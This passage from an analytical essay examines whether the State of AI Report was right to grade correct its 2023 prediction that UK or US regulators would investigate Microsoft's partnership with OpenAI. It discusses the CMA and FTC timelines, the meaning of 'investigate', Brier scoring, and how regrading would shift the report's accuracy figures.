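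Ferguson kept the investigation going, and in early 2025 FTC staff were still meeting companies and collecting information. About a year later, the agency sent demands to at least six of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). The agency wanted to know whether Microsoft made its software harder to use on other clouds, and how it bundled AI and security features into products such as Windows and Office. Judging by press reports, the demands focus more on Microsoft's own products than on its agreements with OpenAI.

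Feiner (2026) reported in *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target* that the investigation was still open around the beginning of June 2026. William Kovacic, a former FTC chair, told her that agencies usually gather this kind of information fairly early in an investigation. Microsoft said it was cooperating and that its practices promoted competition.

As of December 2026, the investigation still appears to be open. I've seen no public report of a lawsuit or a decision to close it. But the FTC could end it without an announcement, and Feiner noted that both remaining commissioners were Republicans, so there was no commissioner from the other party to object or publicise the decision.

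The FTC began a separate inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in September 2026. *FTC to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the inquiry would examine risks to consumers, after reports of AI systems acting out of control. Like the FTC's 2023 investigation of OpenAI, the inquiry is about consumer protection and does not concern Microsoft's investment.

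## Was the prediction rightly graded as correct?

The grade was right because the CMA's case alone fulfilled the prediction. The FTC's study is weaker evidence, but the State of AI Report treats the two as equal in explaining the grade.

### The grade and the rules behind it

The *State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich, 2024) came out on 10 October 2024, two days before the twelve months ended. On the slide reviewing the previous year's predictions, Benaich and his co-author, Alex Chalmers, marked this one "YES" and gave one line of evidence: "Both regulators are investigating this partnership." Both inquiries were still open. The CMA was collecting answers from the two companies, and the FTC's study would continue for another three months.

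*The Calls We Got Right*, a page on State of AI Report's website, is worded more carefully. It says that the CMA "began examining" in December 2023 whether the partnership had created a relevant merger situation, and that the FTC "issued orders examining" Microsoft's investment alongside others. This describes what each regulator did and avoids "investigating", the word most open to dispute.

The State of AI Report's accuracy page defines a partial as a prediction that was "directionally right but failed a specific condition", such as a threshold that events approached but did not cross. The authors grade their own predictions and acknowledge that this involves judgement. They advise readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion" and publish a reason for every grade so that others can disagree.

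Some of the hits are doubtful too. In October 2023 the State of AI Report predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. The original wording is preserved in *Will a large AI company (e.g. OpenAI) acquire an inference-focused AI chip company*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, where traders gave it a 31 per cent chance. A year later the report's slide had changed "acquires" to "acquires or builds", and the report counted the prediction as correct because Altman was reportedly raising money for chips and several technology giants were designing their own. The State of AI Report scorecard now admits the change, but the report's accuracy page still promises never to edit the original wording.

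The State of AI Report also marked as correct its prediction that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of a major chart. Its evidence was a song from before the prediction and another that reached number 27 in Germany. Grades like these appear on the same slide as the Microsoft and OpenAI grade, so that grade needs checking against the exact words of the prediction.

### Most of the wording is easy to satisfy

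Because the prediction used the word "or", an investigation by either of the two regulators Benaich named was enough to make it correct. The Irish Times' *EU examines Microsoft’s ties to OpenAI* (2024) reported that by January 2024 the European Commission was also looking at the partnership, but that could not have made the prediction correct because Benaich had not named the Commission.

The words "the deal" are a little harder to judge. The CMA mainly wanted to know whether Microsoft's control over OpenAI had grown around the time of Altman's dismissal, a narrower question than whether the investment itself was a problem. But its invitation to comment asked about the partnership "or any changes thereto", and it then examined the whole relationship. The FTC's orders covered the Microsoft deal and two others, though the headline of *Lina Khan takes on AI with FTC inquiry into Microsoft’s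 OpenAI partnership* (O'Brien, 2024) mentioned only the Microsoft deal.

Both regulators acted on competition grounds. The CMA opened its case because it saw a reasonable chance that Microsoft had gained more control over OpenAI and that competition in the UK would suffer substantially as a result. When the FTC announced its orders, it said it wanted to understand how the partnerships affected "the competitive landscape".

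Both regulators also acted before the deadline, the CMA eight weeks after the prediction and the FTC fifteen weeks after it, so it made no difference that the State of AI Report graded the prediction two days early.

### Did either regulator "investigate"?

A strict reader can make a good case that neither did so in time. The CMA asked for comments "in advance of the CMA's formal investigation starting". It did not give notice that it had enough information "to begin an investigation" until 4 March 2025, almost five months after the deadline. Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority launched a merger investigation into Microsoft and OpenAI* uses that date for the launch.

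The FTC's 6(b) study was not an enforcement case. Nover's *Antitrust regulators zero in on AI* called it "merely an inquiry" and pointed out that the FTC would have to open a formal investigation before deciding whether to sue. In June 2024, after the US agencies had agreed which of them would handle Microsoft and OpenAI, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #37* was still discussing what an investigation "will likely focus on". The FTC's wider investigation of Microsoft, which did cover the partnership, became public only on 27 November 2024, more than six weeks too late for the prediction.

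However, the CMA itself called the earlier stage an investigation. Its final decision says it "opened its investigation on 8 December 2023". It used similar language at the time, when the Financial Times' *UK and US regulators examine Microsoft's ties to OpenAI* quoted it as having "decided to investigate". The same article described the step as gathering information before a formal investigation, so people were already using the word in both senses.

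The CMA's actions matter more than the label it gave them. Its mergers intelligence staff open a case only if they see a reasonable chance that it will meet the test for an in-depth investigation. They had considered this partnership in February 2023 and taken no action, so opening a case in December was a real decision about a particular deal. OpenAI answered the first compulsory demand for information on 20 December, twelve days after the case opened.

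Competition lawyers also date the CMA's investigation from December 2023. Macfarlanes wrote of a "15-month investigation", and Weil, which represented Microsoft, said it opened in December 2023. Even Nover, who would not call the FTC's study an investigation, wrote in January 2024 that the CMA was "already investigating".

The ordinary reading of "investigate" is better. Benaich was writing for a general audience interested in AI, and he did not mention formal stages or enforcement. Few people would use the word in the strict sense, which covers only the day the CMA announced its decision on Microsoft and OpenAI and excludes the fifteen months it spent issuing compulsory demands and reading internal documents.

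The FTC's study less clearly counts as an investigation. Requiring companies to answer questions about a deal's effect on competition is an investigation in everyday English, but someone who knows US competition law could reasonably disagree. If only the FTC had acted, a grade of "partial" would have been defensible.

The outcomes of the two inquiries do not affect the grade, because the prediction was only that a regulator would investigate. Regulators often investigate a deal and then take no action.

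### How hard was the forecast?

The State of AI Report gave no probability for its prediction, so the grade of correct doesn't show how good the forecast was. Someone who thought an investigation 55 per cent likely could have published the same sentence as someone who thought it 95 per cent likely.

Grading a prediction only as right or wrong gives the same credit to a forecaster who put the probability at 95% and one who put it at 55%. Forecasters often measure the difference with a Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, one common version is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. In this case the more confident forecaster would have scored 0.0025 and the cautious one 0.2025. If no regulator had acted, they would have scored 0.9025 and 0.3025.

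Naming two regulators made the prediction more likely to come true. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a 40 per cent chance of investigating and that they decided independently. The chance that at least one would investigate is then 1 − (0.6 × 0.6), or 64 per cent. The real advantage was probably smaller, because the same news could prompt both regulators to act.

Regulators in both countries were also already worried about large technology companies and AI. The State of AI Report argues on its accuracy page that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of its predictions concern events that rarely happen. That argument is fair for many of the predictions but less convincing for this one, since Microsoft had just invested $10 billion in the best-known AI company, and two of the regulators most likely to care needed only to start asking questions for it to come true.

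On the other hand, the CMA had decided in February 2023 not to investigate, and it needed a new reason to change its mind. It got one when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. In Air Street Press' *State of AI newsletter* (2023), published two days after the CMA opened its case, Benaich and Chalmers called the affair "one of the more mystifying developments we've witnessed". The British half of the prediction therefore came true through an event they had not foreseen.

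The FTC's inquiry depended less on Altman's dismissal. Two of the three partnerships it studied involved Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the dismissal, so the FTC might well have sent its orders anyway. But without the dismissal, the prediction's grade would have rested on the more doubtful of the two inquiries. The State of AI Report made a sensible forecast and was lucky that such clear evidence for it turned up.

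### What a different grade would change

The State of AI Report publishes two accuracy figures. The strict one is the number of hits divided by the number of graded predictions, and the other also counts each partial as half a hit. The 2023 list had five hits, two partials and three misses, so its second figure is (5 + 1) ÷ 10, or 60 per cent. For all 69 predictions graded since 2018, the second figure is (33 + 6.5) ÷ 69, or about 57 per cent.

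A strict reader might grade this prediction as a partial or a miss. The rule about approaching a threshold supports a partial, but the State of AI Report has also given misses to predictions that came true late, including a 2018 prediction that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the US-China trade war. The report argues that a one-year deadline should penalize a forecast for being early.

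| Grade for this prediction | 2023 list, hits only | 2023 list, with half credit | All 69, hits only | All 69, with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit (as published) | 50% | 60% | 47.8% | 57.2% |
| Partial | 40% | 55% | 46.4% | 56.5% |
| Miss | 40% | 50% | 46.4% | 55.8% |

Regrading the prediction as a miss would lower the score for the 2023 list by ten points, but the score for the whole record by less than one and a half points.

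A different grade would matter more to the authors' conclusions about policy. In Air Street Press (2024), Benaich wrote that the team "did better on industry and policy questions" that year. Across the 2018 to 2024 lists, their policy predictions score 67 per cent with half credit for partials, against 59 per cent for all subjects. But the policy score comes from only six predictions, with three hits, two partials and one miss. Changing this one to a partial would lower the score to 58 per cent, and changing it to a miss would lower it to 50 per cent. Six predictions are too few to show that the authors are especially good at predicting policy.

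The doubtful grades elsewhere on the 2023 list matter more. If the chip and song predictions were misses, the list would score 40 per cent even if the Microsoft and OpenAI prediction still counted as a hit. The State of AI Report also gave a partial to its prediction that a regulator or other body would investigate a generative AI media company over misuse in the 2024 US election, with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time." Under the report's own rules that looks like a miss, which would lower the score further, to 35 per cent.

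### A sharper question

The argument over "investigate" would never have arisen if the authors had named a specific official act. Four possible versions show how much depends on that choice:

| What the regulator had to do by 12 October 2024 | Result |
|---|---|
| The CMA invites comments on the partnership as a possible merger | Yes, on 8 December 2023 |
| The FTC issues compulsory orders about the partnership's effect on competition | Yes, on 25 January 2024 |
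| The CMA starts phase 1 of a merger inquiry | No, it started on 5 March 2025 |
| The CMA opens an in-depth investigation, or the FTC sues over the partnership | No |

*When will the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) file a civil complaint* (2023), from the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, is an example of a more exact question. It concerned the FTC's consumer protection investigation of OpenAI. Complaints filed in court or within the agency both counted, but a sealed complaint counted only once it became public. Forecasters assigned probabilities to three periods and to no complaint before 13 July 2024, which was the correct answer.

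A question on Manifold, at the other extreme, asked whether the FTC's study would lead to any important change. Its creator planned to judge personally whether the inquiry had affected the pace or risks of AI, and intended to leave the terms "fairly vague". Traders gave it an 11 per cent chance. That question matters more than whether a regulator sends out a questionnaire, but two honest people could disagree about the answer years later.

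Benaich could have made a short but precise prediction: "By 12 October 2024, the CMA will start phase 1 of a merger inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, or the FTC will announce compulsory orders about its effect on competition (70 per cent)." The percentage is only an example. This prediction would have come true on 25 January 2024, when the FTC announced such orders. A separate probability for the CMA inquiry would have shown how far he expected the British regulator to go. The CMA did not start phase 1 by the deadline.
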